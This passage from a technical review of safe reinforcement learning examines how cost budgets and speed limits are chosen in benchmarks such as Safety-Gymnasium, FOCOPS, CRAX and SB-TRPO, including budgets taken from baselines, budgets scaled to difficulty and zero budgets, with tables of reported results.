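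The metric also accounts for episodes that end early. If Hopper exceeds the speed limit for 20 steps and then falls, ending the episode, its cost is only 20, within a budget of 25, although it was in violation the whole time. Its longest violation divided by the episode length is 1, the worst possible score. In the first third of training on Hopper's velocity task, TRPO-Lagrangian had lower episode costs than SAC-LB but also much shorter episodes. Its EMCC was higher, 0.85 against 0.76, and Eckel and colleagues conclude that it explored less safely than SAC-LB early in training. With three seeds, the difference in EMCC is weak evidence at best.

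An unsafe policy can have a low EMCC. On three levels of Circle2D, TRPO-Lagrangian learned to cut straight through the forbidden region. The crossing took about nine steps, and its cost of 9 was nearly twice the budget. Yet this gives an EMCC of roughly 9/50, or 0.18, among the lowest values in the experiment. Eckel and colleagues recognise this and advise reading the metric together with the cost curve.

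The same caution applies to their results on the Point's circle task. SAC-Lagrangian was in violation on 33 per cent of training steps and TRPO-Lagrangian on 17 per cent, but SAC-Lagrangian had the lower EMCC throughout. They treat SAC-Lagrangian's exploration as safer. That is reasonable if long violations cause most of the harm, but not if the harm comes from entering the forbidden area at all, since many short violations can mean many entries.

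Batch size also probably biases the metric somewhat against TRPO and CPO. Their batches held at least ten episodes, while the SAC-based methods collected one episode at a time, and the maximum over ten episodes tends to be higher than the value for a single episode.

Few researchers seem to have adopted EMCC. For related problems, Tomilin and colleagues use the average excess over the budget during training, and Tetteh and Fleming use the worst tenth of episodes after training. Eckel and colleagues suggest building a training objective from EMCC. Designers who used it as a constraint would still have to choose a limit, namely the longest violation they would tolerate.

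## How are budgets set from what a baseline policy does?

Instead of reusing a default, an experimenter can train a robot that ignores safety and base the number on what that robot does. The full procedure has four steps:

1. Train a policy on reward alone, usually with PPO, for a fixed number of steps.
2. Measure the trained robot's speed or its cost per episode.
3. Take a fraction of that figure, such as half, as the limit.
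4. Train the constrained methods under that limit, and adjust it if they all succeed easily or all fail.

The third step almost guarantees that the constraint binds, which a fixed budget of 25 does not do on every task. The fourth makes the comparison informative, because a test can't rank methods that all pass or all fail. Some projects publish the fraction without mentioning any adjustment, while others say only that they looked for budgets of suitable difficulty.

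### Half of what PPO reached

Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020) introduced the FOCOPS algorithm in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* and tested it on six simulated robots that walk, run or swim. The cost of each step is the robot's speed. There is no per-step limit, so the budget restricts the robot's average speed. For each robot, they trained unconstrained PPO on a million samples and set the budget to 50 per cent of the cost it reached. The budgets range from 20.14 for the Humanoid to 151.99 for HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner.

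These budgets are discounted totals, with a discount factor of 0.99. The pseudocode indicates this, and the HalfCheetah results support it. FOCOPS finished HalfCheetah with a reward of 1,612 and a cost of 152. The reward comes mostly from forward speed, so if the cost were an undiscounted sum of speeds, it would have been about as large as the reward. With this discount factor, a robot that moves at a steady 1 metre per second for 1,000 steps has a cost of about 100, so the Ant's budget of 103.12 corresponds to a steady speed of about 1.03 metres per second.

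Safety-Gymnasium also halves a value measured from a PPO baseline, but uses the result as the per-step speed limit. According to its *Safe Velocity* page, the limit is 50 per cent of the maximum speed the robot reached after PPO had converged, with a million steps of training. The budget is the usual 25. The page mentions "extensive experiments" but doesn't report what they compared.

The table sets the two projects side by side, with all speeds in metres per second. Safety-Gymnasium has published two sets of limits.

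| Robot | FOCOPS budget | As a steady speed | Safety-Gymnasium limit, version 0 | Safety-Gymnasium limit, version 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 103.12 | 1.03 | 2.57 | 2.62 |
| HalfCheetah | 151.99 | 1.52 | 2.88 | 3.21 |
| Hopper | 82.75 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.74 |
| Humanoid | 20.14 | 0.20 | 2.35 | 1.41 |
| Swimmer | 24.52 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Walker2d | 81.89 | 0.82 | 1.71 | 2.34 |

"Half of PPO after a million steps" can evidently give different budgets, partly because the projects measured different things. Safety-Gymnasium used the top speed, whereas a discounted total reflects average speed, mostly over the first couple of hundred steps. That total also stays very low if a humanoid falls early and the episode ends, which may be why the humanoid's FOCOPS budget is so low.

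Safety-Gymnasium's limits also changed between versions. The Humanoid's limit fell by 40 per cent and the Swimmer's rose nearly fivefold. The documentation lists both sets of limits but does not explain the change.

The easiest level of CRAX gives the Ant the same speed limit as Safety-Gymnasium, 2.62 metres per second. Tomilin and colleagues label this limit 1.0 times their baseline and use 0.75 and 0.5 for the harder levels. Safety-Gymnasium, however, reports 2.62 as half of PPO's top speed, which puts that top speed at about 5.24. The hardest CRAX limit, 1.31, is therefore half of the CRAX baseline but a quarter of the top speed implied by Safety-Gymnasium. Limits in the two benchmarks can be compared in metres per second, but not as fractions of a baseline.

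Zhang and colleagues derived only some of their budgets from PPO. In a second set of experiments, they used the Circle task from Achiam and colleagues with the same geometry, reward and cost function, but raised the budget for both the Ant and the Humanoid from 10 to 50 without explaining why. With the discount factor of 0.995 that they used there, a budget of 50 lets a robot spend about a quarter of a 1,000-step episode outside the permitted strip if the unsafe steps are spread evenly.

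### A recommendation that FOCOPS did not make

Later work has credited the FOCOPS paper with the benchmark's default cost limit. In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) trained four robots on velocity tasks with Safety-Gymnasium's speed limits. In an appendix, they give the cost limit as 25, "as recommended in the original paper", and cite the FOCOPS paper by Zhang and colleagues.

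Zhang and colleagues describe a procedure for setting the budgets in the FOCOPS experiments and do not recommend a fixed value. The budget closest to 25 is the Swimmer's 24.52, which they obtained from the Swimmer's own baseline.

A budget from FOCOPS would also mean something different in the later tasks. In FOCOPS, cost is the sum of discounted speeds, so a budget of 25 would hold the Ant to about 0.25 metres per second. In the 2026 experiments, cost is the number of steps above a speed limit, so the same budget lets the Ant run at 2.62 metres per second throughout and faster on 25 steps. The number more likely comes from Safety-Gymnasium, whose developers use 25 and whose speed limits the 2026 paper adopts, though this is an inference.

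The paper is also unclear about which budget the velocity experiments used. The main text gives a limit of 5 for each 1,000-step episode, but the appendix and its table of settings give 25. The published code would presumably show which was used.

On navigation tasks, Li, Kooij and Spaan used a budget of 10 for episodes of 400 steps, while Safety Gym uses 25 for 1,000 steps. Both budgets allow 2.5% of steps to be unsafe. They also allow a robot the same simulated time in danger, because Li, Kooij and Spaan made each step 2.5 times as long. They don't present their budget as a conversion of Safety Gym's, but it shows that researchers can carry a default over to a new set-up without loosening or tightening it, provided they adjust for episode length.

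### Budgets that grow with difficulty

Another approach is to set budgets by task difficulty. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) used six Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with a budget of 5 for three velocity tasks, 20 for reaching a goal, 35 for pushing an object and 40 for pressing buttons. They argue that using the same budget for every task is often uninformative, because a loose limit makes simple tasks trivial and a tight one makes complex tasks infeasible.

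They call this a standard protocol and cite a review of the field. It is one common practice, but the benchmarks with a budget of 25 use that same number for tasks of very different difficulty.

Li, Ruan and Geng explain how they ranked the navigation tasks. In the goal task, the robot only has to avoid static obstacles. The push task adds an object to move, and the button task adds moving obstacles. They don't explain how they got budgets of 20, 35 and 40 from this ranking, and they report no unconstrained baseline.

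Ji and colleagues published PPO costs for the Point robot, which allow a rough comparison if the tasks are the level 1 versions, as the listed obstacles suggest. In that case, the budgets are about 42 per cent of PPO's cost on the goal task, 60 per cent on the push task and 26 per cent on the button task. The button task has the largest budget in absolute terms but the smallest relative to PPO's cost, so budgets scaled to difficulty can differ considerably from budgets scaled to a baseline.

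To test their reasoning, they repeated the experiments with a budget of 20 on every task. They compared PPO-Lagrangian, which received the true cost, with three methods that had to learn the constraint from labels: PbCRL, which is the paper's new method, and the earlier PPO-BT and RLSF. The returns on the two hardest tasks were as follows.

| Method | Push, budget 35 | Push, budget 20 | Button, budget 40 | Button, budget 20 |
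|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 4.77 | 1.81 | 8.96 | 2.62 |
| PbCRL | 3.20 | 1.77 | 8.73 | 1.78 |
| PPO-BT | 4.09 | 1.90 | 9.01 | 1.97 |
| RLSF | 1.07 | 0.73 | −2.01 | −2.73 |

With the smaller budgets, PPO-Lagrangian lost 62 per cent of its return on the push task and 71 per cent on the button task. Li, Ruan and Geng conclude that performance collapsed for all methods, with returns so near zero that nobody could tell the methods apart. That overstates the fall, since PPO-Lagrangian still earned 1.81 and 2.62, and RLSF had performed badly even with the larger budgets.

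The methods could also still be told apart by their costs. On the push task, the range of the three best returns narrowed from 3.20–4.77 to 1.77–1.90. But PPO-BT finished with a cost of 28 on that task and 26 on the button task, well above the budget of 20, while PbCRL finished at about 21 and 19.

On the easy tasks, the uniform budget of 20 was four times as large as the original. PPO-Lagrangian's cost finished between 19.5 and 20.8 on all three velocity tasks, which suggests that the larger budget was still binding. PPO-Lagrangian's return rose by only 7 per cent on HalfCheetah, 6 per cent on the Humanoid and less than 1 per cent on Walker2d. The ranking of the methods by return stayed the same, except that PPO-Lagrangian overtook PPO-BT on the Humanoid.

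The experiment therefore supports half of the argument. A tight budget can reduce the rewards on hard tasks so much that they are little use for comparing the methods, but a budget of 20 did not make the easy tasks trivial.

### Budgets found by trial

Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025) appear to have set the default budgets in *HASARD* mainly by trial and error. *HASARD* is a benchmark of six tasks built on the engine of the video game Doom, with no simulated robot bodies. An agent sees the scene in first person and has to do things such as collect weapons without exceeding its carrying capacity, or pick up health items without picking up poison. The paper describes the budgets as "empirically determined" to be a substantial challenge with some margin for error, and doesn't tie them to a fixed fraction of a baseline.

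The budgets can be estimated from the results of PPOPID, a variant of PPO-Lagrangian with a more responsive multiplier, because it usually finishes close to its budget. On the middle difficulty level, its costs were 50.3, 50.4 and 50.8 on three tasks and 4.9, 5.1 and 5.2 on the others, so the budgets are probably 50 and 5. If so, the budget is half of unconstrained PPO's cost on the weapon-carrying task but only 8 per cent of it on the health-item task, which means the budgets are not a fixed fraction of that cost.

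CRAX, led by HASARD's first author, Tristan Tomilin, had much the same aim. Tomilin and colleagues wanted a benchmark that current methods couldn't immediately solve but on which progress was possible. They kept the budget at 25 and varied the tasks instead, so that most existing methods could learn a reasonable policy on the easiest level and the hardest level left plenty of room for improvement. In the goal task, for example, higher levels have more hazards.

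Changing the task rather than the budget has the advantage of being easier for readers to notice. They can see that a course has more hazards, but a budget of 35 instead of 20 is only a line in a table of settings. In both cases, the designers aim for a level of difficulty that suits the algorithms, without considering how much harm the robot would do at that level.

### Safe compared with what?

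When a limit is taken from a baseline, what counts as safe depends on how unsafely one algorithm happened to behave. If better tuning let PPO train the Ant to run at 8 metres per second, the 50 per cent rule would raise the speed limit from 2.62 to 4 metres per second, although the Ant's legs and surroundings would not have changed. A poorly trained baseline produces a very strict limit.

The theory behind FOCOPS assumes that the robot meets its budget before training begins, but Zhang and colleagues report that the Swimmer did not. The reason seems to be that PPO had learned to swim so slowly that the budget, half of PPO's total speed, was below that of an untrained robot thrashing about. Such a budget is a good way to test an algorithm, but it is hard to make sense of as a speed limit for safety.

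The rule has an even stranger effect when the budget limits collisions and other unsafe events. In Ji and colleagues' results, PPO's cost on the Car's button task was about eight times its cost on the Point's goal task. A budget of half the baseline would therefore allow the Car about eight times as many unsafe steps, only because PPO had taken that many more.

Budgets that grow with difficulty have a similar problem. Li, Ruan and Geng allow 40 unsafe steps for pressing buttons and 20 for reaching a goal, but a collision does just as much damage when it is harder to avoid. People sometimes accept more risk for a harder task when the task is also worth more. That would be a reason for the larger budget, but Li, Ruan and Geng give a different one.

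Setting the limit as a fraction of a baseline can be defended because a benchmark is meant to measure algorithms, not to certify robots. As with the shared budget of 25, any limit applied to all the algorithms is adequate if it restricts them and they can meet it, and a fraction of a baseline is a convenient way to find one. This method also adjusts the limit to the robot's body. PPO's top speed, inferred from the current limits and the 50 per cent rule, was about 1.5 metres per second for Hopper and 6.4 for HalfCheetah. A single limit of 2 metres per second for both robots would never have restricted Hopper and would have been severe for HalfCheetah.

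A limit derived from a baseline policy stays fixed once a benchmark publishes it. In the current version of Safety-Gymnasium, the Ant's speed limit is 2.6222 metres per second for every user, however fast the Ant runs under their own PPO policy.

This reply is convincing for comparisons between algorithms, but less convincing when papers describe the same numbers as safety requirements. Li, Ruan and Geng state that their method achieves "superior alignment with true safety requirements". In their robot experiments, the true requirements are the simulator's cost function and the budget they chose for each task. Their results show that the method can recover a hidden threshold from labels, which is a real achievement, but not that anyone actually requires a limit of 35 unsafe steps.

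Zhang and colleagues likewise describe constraints as a more natural way to quantify safety requirements than penalties in the reward. That may well be true when there is a safety requirement to quantify, but in their own experiments they based the budget on how fast PPO ran.

HASARD notes that real safety requirements vary widely, from autonomous driving, where perfect safety is unattainable, to nuclear reactor control, which leaves no margin for error. It provides an adjustable budget for cases like driving and separate tasks with hard constraints for cases like reactor control.

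### Choosing the budget after seeing the results

A second objection is about the comparison between methods, so the reply about benchmarks doesn't answer it. A shared default keeps researchers from choosing a budget that favors their own method. Those who adjust the budget until the methods' results differ lose that protection, and may make such a choice without meaning to mislead anyone.

The uniform-budget test by Li, Ruan and Geng lets readers check how much could depend on this. The table shows the number of tasks, out of six, on which each method's mean cost was at or below the budget.

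| Method | Task-specific budgets | Uniform budget of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| PbCRL | 6 | 4 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 4 |
| PPO-BT | 1 | 0 |
| RLSF | 6 | 6 |

With the task-specific budgets, PbCRL met the constraint on every task, while PPO-Lagrangian met it on only half, even though PPO-Lagrangian had access to the true cost. With the uniform budget, the two methods did equally well.

Nothing suggests that Li, Ruan and Geng picked their budgets for this reason, and they published the uniform results themselves. PbCRL's two failures were also narrow, with costs of 20.25 and 20.66 against a budget of 20, and PPO-Lagrangian's three failures under the original budgets were nearly as close. Most of the change is probably noise. But under a strict cut-off, noise can decide whether a method passes, and anyone free to choose the cut-off can change which methods pass.

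The FOCOPS results raise a similar issue about how strictly to apply the budget. Zhang and colleagues report that FOCOPS earned the most reward on five of the six speed tasks while approximately satisfying the constraint. Its mean cost was 0.2 per cent over the budget on HalfCheetah and 3 per cent over on Swimmer. The older CPO method stayed within the budget on all six tasks. Safety Gym ranks every violating agent below every compliant one, so under its rule CPO would have beaten FOCOPS on those two tasks despite earning less reward. That penalty seems unreasonable for such small overshoots, but it is better to set the tolerance before seeing which method would benefit from it.

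A rule like the one Zhang and colleagues used leaves researchers less room to adjust the budget than choosing it for its difficulty does, because PPO's behaviour determines the budget before any constrained method has run. Researchers still choose the fraction, the baseline algorithm and how long to train it, and each choice can change the budget considerably.

Zhang and colleagues also trained FOCOPS with budgets of 25, 50 and 75 per cent of PPO's cost and found that it learned to satisfy the constraint at all three. They did not report the rival methods at 25 and 75 per cent, so it is unclear whether FOCOPS would still have outperformed them at those budgets. The gaps at 50 per cent varied widely between robots. On the Humanoid, FOCOPS earned a reward of 4,530 and PPO-Lagrangian 471, while on the Swimmer they earned 31.9 and 29.7. The lead on the Humanoid is large enough that it would probably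 survive a different fraction, but the lead on the Swimmer might not.

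## When is the budget zero, and what changes?

Some researchers avoid choosing a positive number by setting the budget to zero. Costs are never negative, so a clean episode can't make up for a bad one, and the average can be zero only if practically every episode has a cost of zero:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} c_t\Big]=0\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \Pr\bigl(c_t>0 \text{ for some } t\bigr)=0 .$$

When the budget is zero, the robot must stay safe "almost surely", meaning with probability one. *Assured RL* (2020) likewise states that a policy satisfying every constraint almost surely has an expected total damage of zero.

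A zero budget also removes most of the confusion about units. An episode with no unsafe steps has a total cost of zero under any discount factor, episode length or cost weight, whereas 25 unsafe steps can have a total cost of 25 or 2.5 depending on the discount factor. The choice of per-step limit still matters, because it determines which steps count as unsafe.

Even a very small positive budget differs in kind from a budget of zero, because it allows unsafe steps for as long as the robot runs. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1 and every other step has a cost of 0, a budget of 0.05 per episode allows an unsafe step in one episode out of twenty.

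A toy problem in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) shows that a budget on average damage and a limit that must hold with probability one have the same effect when both are zero. At each step the agent goes left, which earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, or right, which ends the episode. Under an average budget of *c*, the best policy goes left with probability *c*/(1 + *c*). With a budget of 5, it goes left five times in six, so about one episode in six has no damage and about one in six has ten units or more. If a limit of 5 must hold with probability one, the best policy does exactly 5 units of damage in every episode. With a budget of zero, the agent never goes left under either rule.

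### A multiplier that cannot come down

With *d* = 0, the usual rule for updating the Lagrange multiplier λ becomes

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda+\eta\,J_c ,\qquad J_c\ge 0 ,$$

so λ can never fall. For the invented costs of 65, 45 and 15 used earlier to illustrate the rule, a budget of 25 took the multiplier from 0.40 to 0.60 and back to 0.50. A budget of zero takes it from 0.65 to 1.10 to 1.25. It stops rising only when a whole batch of episodes contains no cost at all, and if it has overshot by then, nothing brings it back.

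*Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2025) explains why this destabilises training. The part of the policy's gradient that comes from cost grows in proportion to λ, so a violation late in training can cause a huge update. *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the same problem and mentions an earlier remedy, which divides the whole objective by 1 + λ. This keeps the updates to a reasonable size but reduces the weight on reward to 1/(1 + λ), so the task gradually stops influencing what the robot learns.

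Both papers use a different method, the epigraph form. It requires safety and searches for the smallest number *z* such that some safe policy can do the task at a cost, such as time or energy, of at most *z*. In effect, the budget now limits the task cost instead of the safety cost. Because *z* is subtracted from the task cost and doesn't multiply anything, a large *z* doesn't inflate the gradients. In simulations of several robots working together, Zhang, So and colleagues report stable training with the same settings on every task.

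A zero budget also violates an assumption behind much of the theory. Slater's condition requires a policy whose cost is at most *d* − φ, where *d* is the budget and φ is some positive slack. *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022) calls the condition mild in practice, because people usually know of such a policy. A robot that stands still in a safe place will often satisfy it when the budget is 25, but a budget of zero would require a negative cost, which is impossible.

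The slack limits how large the multiplier has to be. *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) proves that, with suitably scaled rewards, the best multiplier is at most 1/φ, where φ is the slack. Without that scaling, the numerator is the reward lost by using the policy with slack. Slack can't exceed the budget, so the bound is at best 1 for a budget of 1 and 100 for a budget of 0.01, and there is no bound for a budget of zero.

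In *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021), "zero constraint violation" means never exceeding the budget, which is different from zero cost. The method trains against a slightly stricter constraint so that small errors don't lead to a breach. An experimenter with a budget of 25 could train with 24, but one with a budget of zero would have to train with −1, which is impossible to meet if costs are never negative. *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP* (2022) constructs problems without slack, meaning that no policy can stay strictly below the budget, in which no method that learns from another policy's data can ensure zero violation. That is a worst-case result, and ordinary robot tasks may be easier.

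### When a finite penalty is enough

Losing the guarantee doesn't mean that the penalty has to be infinite. Suppose a robot makes a single choice between a detour, with a reward of 1 and no cost, and a shortcut, with a reward of 3 and a cost of 1. If it takes the shortcut with probability *p*, its penalised reward is

$$1+2p-\lambda p = 1+(2-\lambda)\,p .$$

Any λ above 2 makes the detour the best choice and brings the cost to exactly zero. A penalty of 2.1 is therefore enough, even though no policy can have a cost below the budget. The multiplier can only rise, but it stops once it passes 2 because the cost is then zero. A finite penalty is also enough in any problem with finitely many states and actions in which a zero-cost policy exists, because such a problem is a linear programme and linear programmes don't need Slater's condition.

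Robots usually have continuous actions, and many algorithms choose them at random from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution around a learned mean. Suppose a robot drives along the edge of a platform. It loses one unit of reward for every centimetre between its intended path and the edge, and its random actions add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre to its position. Each step over the edge incurs a cost of 1. If the penalty per unit of cost is $\lambda$, the best intended distance $m$ satisfies $\varphi(m)=1/\lambda$, where $\varphi$ is the standard Gaussian density.

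| Penalty λ | Best distance from the edge | Steps over the edge |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7 cm | 4.8% |
| 100 | 2.7 cm | 0.33% |
| 1,000 | 3.5 cm | 0.027% |
| 10,000 | 4.1 cm | 0.0023% |

The cost approaches zero but never reaches it, because a Gaussian gives every action some probability. Given enough episodes, the multiplier would rise forever. Training could also shrink the noise, but any remaining noise would keep the cost above zero, and removing it entirely would stop the robot from exploring.

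The one-way multiplier and the missing slack come from the constraint and arise with any kind of policy, but the need for an ever larger penalty comes from using a Gaussian policy. Replacing the Gaussian with bounded noise, or running the robot on its mean action after training, can make zero cost attainable without changing the budget. Zero cost may also be attainable with Gaussian actions if the robot can do its task so far from danger that even the most extreme command its motors accept is harmless.

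### SB-TRPO

In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) make the most direct recent case for a zero budget. They accept positive budgets for costs such as battery use or wear, but argue that no amount of cost is meaningfully "acceptable" when any cost means a catastrophe, such as a robot hitting a person. They also object that a positive threshold makes part of the problem statement a tunable setting. They report that the amount of violation needed for learning to progress varied with the algorithm, the network and the task, from well below 1 on velocity and circle tasks to about 10 on the Point's push task and about 17 on the hardest navigation tasks.

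They therefore set the budget of every rival method to zero and designed an algorithm for that setting, motivated by a weakness of CPO. CPO searches for the best policy within a trust region, the set of policies close enough to the current one for estimates to be reliable. If no policy in that region meets the budget, CPO ignores reward and reduces cost as fast as possible. With a budget of zero, this can continue for most of training.

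Wagner and colleagues illustrate the problem with a robot that makes two decisions. It first chooses whether to enter a room. Inside, one action earns a reward safely and another risks a cost. The best policy is to enter and take the safe action. But as long as the robot has some chance of taking the risky action, entering more often raises the expected cost, so CPO never makes the robot more likely to enter. If the robot initially enters 30 per cent of the time, it can never earn more than 30 per cent of the best reward.

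SB-TRPO asks for only part of the possible cost reduction at each update. Let $c_k^*$ be the lowest cost available in the trust region around the current policy $\pi_k$. The next policy solves

$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le J_c(\pi_k)-\beta\,\bigl(J_c(\pi_k)-c_k^*\bigr),$$

within the same trust region. The safety bias β is a number between 0 and 1, set to 0.75 in the main experiments. If the current cost is 20 and the lowest reachable cost is 16, the new policy has to reach 17 or less and can use the remaining freedom to earn reward. A bias of 1 gives CPO back.

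In practice, the algorithm computes one step that improves reward and one that reduces cost, then combines them, using just enough of the cost step to meet the requirement. This avoids the need for a multiplier, which could grow out of control. For finite problems with exact updates, Wagner and colleagues prove that the cost converges to its minimum and, if β is below 1, that the reward converges to the highest achievable at that cost. For the practical version, they prove only that a small enough step brings an improvement under certain conditions.

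The SB-TRPO experiments use seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with the navigation tasks at level 2, the hardest. Each method trained for 20 million steps with five random seeds. The main measures are the share of episodes with no cost and the "safe reward", the average reward when every episode with a violation counts as zero. The table compares SB-TRPO with two of the ten baselines.

| Task | SB-TRPO: cost-free | SB-TRPO: safe reward | CPO: cost-free | CPO: safe reward | TRPO-Lagrangian: cost-free | TRPO-Lagrangian: safe reward |
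|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, circle | 99% | 7.5 | 99% | 0.96 | 81% | 11 |
| Point, push | 79% | 0.33 | 77% | −1.2 | 78% | −0.49 |
| Car, push | 71% | 0.38 | 93% | −1.3 | 89% | −0.19 |
| Point, goal | 68% | 1.6 | 86% | −1.3 | 79% | 0.09 |
| Car, goal | 66% | 1.4 | 82% | −0.73 | 75% | 0.23 |
| Hopper, velocity | 100% | 860 | 100% | 880 | 60% | 72 |
| Swimmer, velocity | 98% | 48 | 99% | −3.8 | 33% | 1.3 |

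SB-TRPO earned a positive reward on every task, while CPO did so on only two. CPO was often safer, but videos show that it achieved this by avoiding the area with the goals and hazards on the Car's goal task, and by sometimes keeping the Swimmer in place or moving it backwards. However, CPO was at least as good as SB-TRPO on Hopper, and a method called P3O earned nearly twice SB-TRPO's safe reward on Swimmer, with 88 per cent of its episodes cost-free.

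None of the methods reached zero cost on the harder tasks. SB-TRPO violated the constraint in about a third of episodes on the two goal tasks, with a mean cost of 18. On the Point robot's goal task, episodes with a violation averaged roughly 56 unsafe steps. The same policies would have counted as safe under the usual budget of 25. Wagner and colleagues attribute the violations to sparse cost signals and noisy estimates, and recommend adding safeguards when the robot is deployed.

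### Was it fair to run the other methods at zero?

The methods compared with SB-TRPO came from the SafePO library, whose developers chose the default settings for a cost limit of 25. Wagner and colleagues changed the limit to zero and kept the other defaults. PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian therefore used an initial multiplier and a multiplier learning rate that nobody had chosen for a limit of zero, where the multiplier can never fall. SB-TRPO also inherited most of its settings, but Wagner and colleagues chose its safety bias after searching values from 0.6 to 0.9.

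A user whose requirement is zero would naturally set the limit to zero, so it is useful to know that standard software then performs badly. The experiment is less informative about how well the older methods could do with some tuning, or with a small positive limit as a practical way to keep violations low.

Wagner and colleagues tested part of this by rerunning four competing methods with a cost budget of 15. The results were very different on two of the four tasks.

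| Method | Limit | Point, goal: cost-free | Point, goal: safe reward | Swimmer: cost-free | Swimmer: safe reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | none | 68% | 1.6 | 98% | 48 |
| C-TRPO | 0 | 88% | −2.2 | 97% | −18 |
| C-TRPO | 15 | 66% | 1.2 | 1% | 0.05 |
| RCPO | 0 | 85% | −0.01 | 67% | 7.0 |
| RCPO | 15 | 71% | 1.0 | 0% | 0 |
| CPO | 0 | 86% | −1.3 | 99% | −3.8 |
| CPO | 15 | 69% | 0.29 | 0.1% | 0.001 |

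On Swimmer, the results on both measures were far worse with the higher limit. Almost every episode now included some speeding, as one would expect from algorithms that treat a budget as a target. But neither measure gives credit for staying within 15, so a policy that kept to that limit in every episode could still score zero on both.

On the Point's goal task, the limit of 15 removed most of SB-TRPO's advantage. C-TRPO, a variant of CPO, had been backing away from the goal. With the limit of 15, it earned three quarters of SB-TRPO's safe reward, with nearly the same share of cost-free episodes. The remaining gap is smaller than the standard deviation of either result. Wagner and colleagues describe the gains on harder tasks as modest, which seems to understate the gain here. SB-TRPO's own mean cost on this task was 18, so the limit of 15 for its rivals was no looser than the cost it achieved.

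A fairer test would run each competing method at several cost limits, such as 1, 5 and 15, and compare methods at equal rates of cost-free episodes. Wagner and colleagues did something similar for their own method, SB-TRPO, and found that varying β traded reward for safety nearly linearly. In theory β changes only how the policy reaches zero cost, but training ends before the cost gets that low, so β affects how safe the final policy is, much as a budget does. An advantage of β is that one value worked reasonably well on all seven tasks.

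The results come from the last 50 training episodes, when actions still included Gaussian noise, although the stated aim is a safe policy for deployment. Every method might have had fewer violations if its policy had taken the mean action instead. The scoring also counts an unsafe episode as zero reward, so a violation improves the score of a policy whose reward is negative. This raised CPO's average on the Point's goal task from −1.5 to −1.3.

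### Strict limits above zero

A limit can be strict without being zero. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, require the total cost of every episode, instead of the average, to stay within the budget. They do this by state augmentation, which means giving the policy an extra input that shows how much of the budget is left. Without discounting, as in their experiments, the input starts at 1 and falls with each cost:

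$$z_{t+1}=z_t-\frac{c_t}{d},\qquad z_0=1 .$$

The robot's observation includes the fraction of its cost budget that remains. With a budget of 20, this fraction is 0.4 after 12 unsafe steps. Once it drops below zero, a fixed penalty replaces the normal reward for the rest of the episode. An ordinary algorithm such as PPO can train on this modified task without a Lagrange multiplier, and the policy can learn to act more cautiously as the budget runs out.

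Sootla and colleagues used budgets from 10 to 40 in their main comparisons, depending on the task. In Safety Gym, they set the budget to the average cost of TRPO, which ignores safety. This budget would not restrict TRPO if it limited only the average cost, but it does as a limit on each episode, because TRPO exceeds its own average in many episodes. Their method kept every test episode within budget on a pendulum task and all but a few in Safety Gym, while Lagrangian TRPO and CPO regularly exceeded the budget.

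The formula doesn't work for a budget of zero because it divides by the budget, *d*. An implementation could avoid the division, but the extra input would then show only whether a violation had already happened. The method would amount to a large penalty that starts with the first unsafe step, and the robot would get no warning before that step.

Strict enforcement also depends on a large enough penalty and successful training. On a double pendulum, raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes over budget, but values of 10,000 and above increased it again, probably for numerical reasons. The method is designed to keep every episode within budget, but in CRAX, where the budget is 25, Tomilin and colleagues found that the PPO version kept even its average cost within budget on only a quarter of the tasks across all difficulty levels, and on one of the eight hardest.

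### Safe states instead of a budget

Reachability methods drop the budget and instead identify the states from which some policy can avoid every future violation. These states form the largest feasible set. Suppose a car moves at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 40 metres to stop. If an obstacle is 50 metres ahead, the car can still avoid it. If the obstacle is 30 metres ahead and the car can't swerve, a crash is inevitable, even though an indicator cost would still be 0 because the car hasn't hit anything yet.

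Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, combine this idea with reward. A function *h*(*s*) gives the size of the violation in state *s*, and is negative when there is room to spare. They replace the sum of costs with the worst value the robot will ever reach,

$$V_h(s)=\max_{t\ge 0} h(s_t)=\max\{h(s),\,V_h(s')\},$$

where $s'$ is the next state, and require it to be at most zero. Averaging can't hide a single bad moment, and the second expression lets the robot learn the value from one step at a time.

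This constraint also has a limit of zero, but it avoids some of the difficulties of a zero budget. If a robot must stay a metre away from people and never comes closer than three, $V_h$ is −2, which leaves two metres of slack. The penalty can then fall as well as rise. It still grows without bound for starting states outside the feasible set, so Yu and colleagues give each state its own multiplier and cap its value. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) explains that a requirement to be safe at every step can't be met from such states, so reachability methods pursue reward inside the feasible set and recovery outside it.

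Yu and colleagues tested their reachability method on a simulated quadrotor that had to follow a circle extending beyond its permitted altitudes of 0.5 to 1.5. The quadrotor learned to follow the circle closely within those altitudes, with no violations at the end of training. SAC-Lagrangian tracked the circle better by leaving the permitted altitudes. However, the reachability method caused more violations early in training because it explored the boundary of the feasible set.

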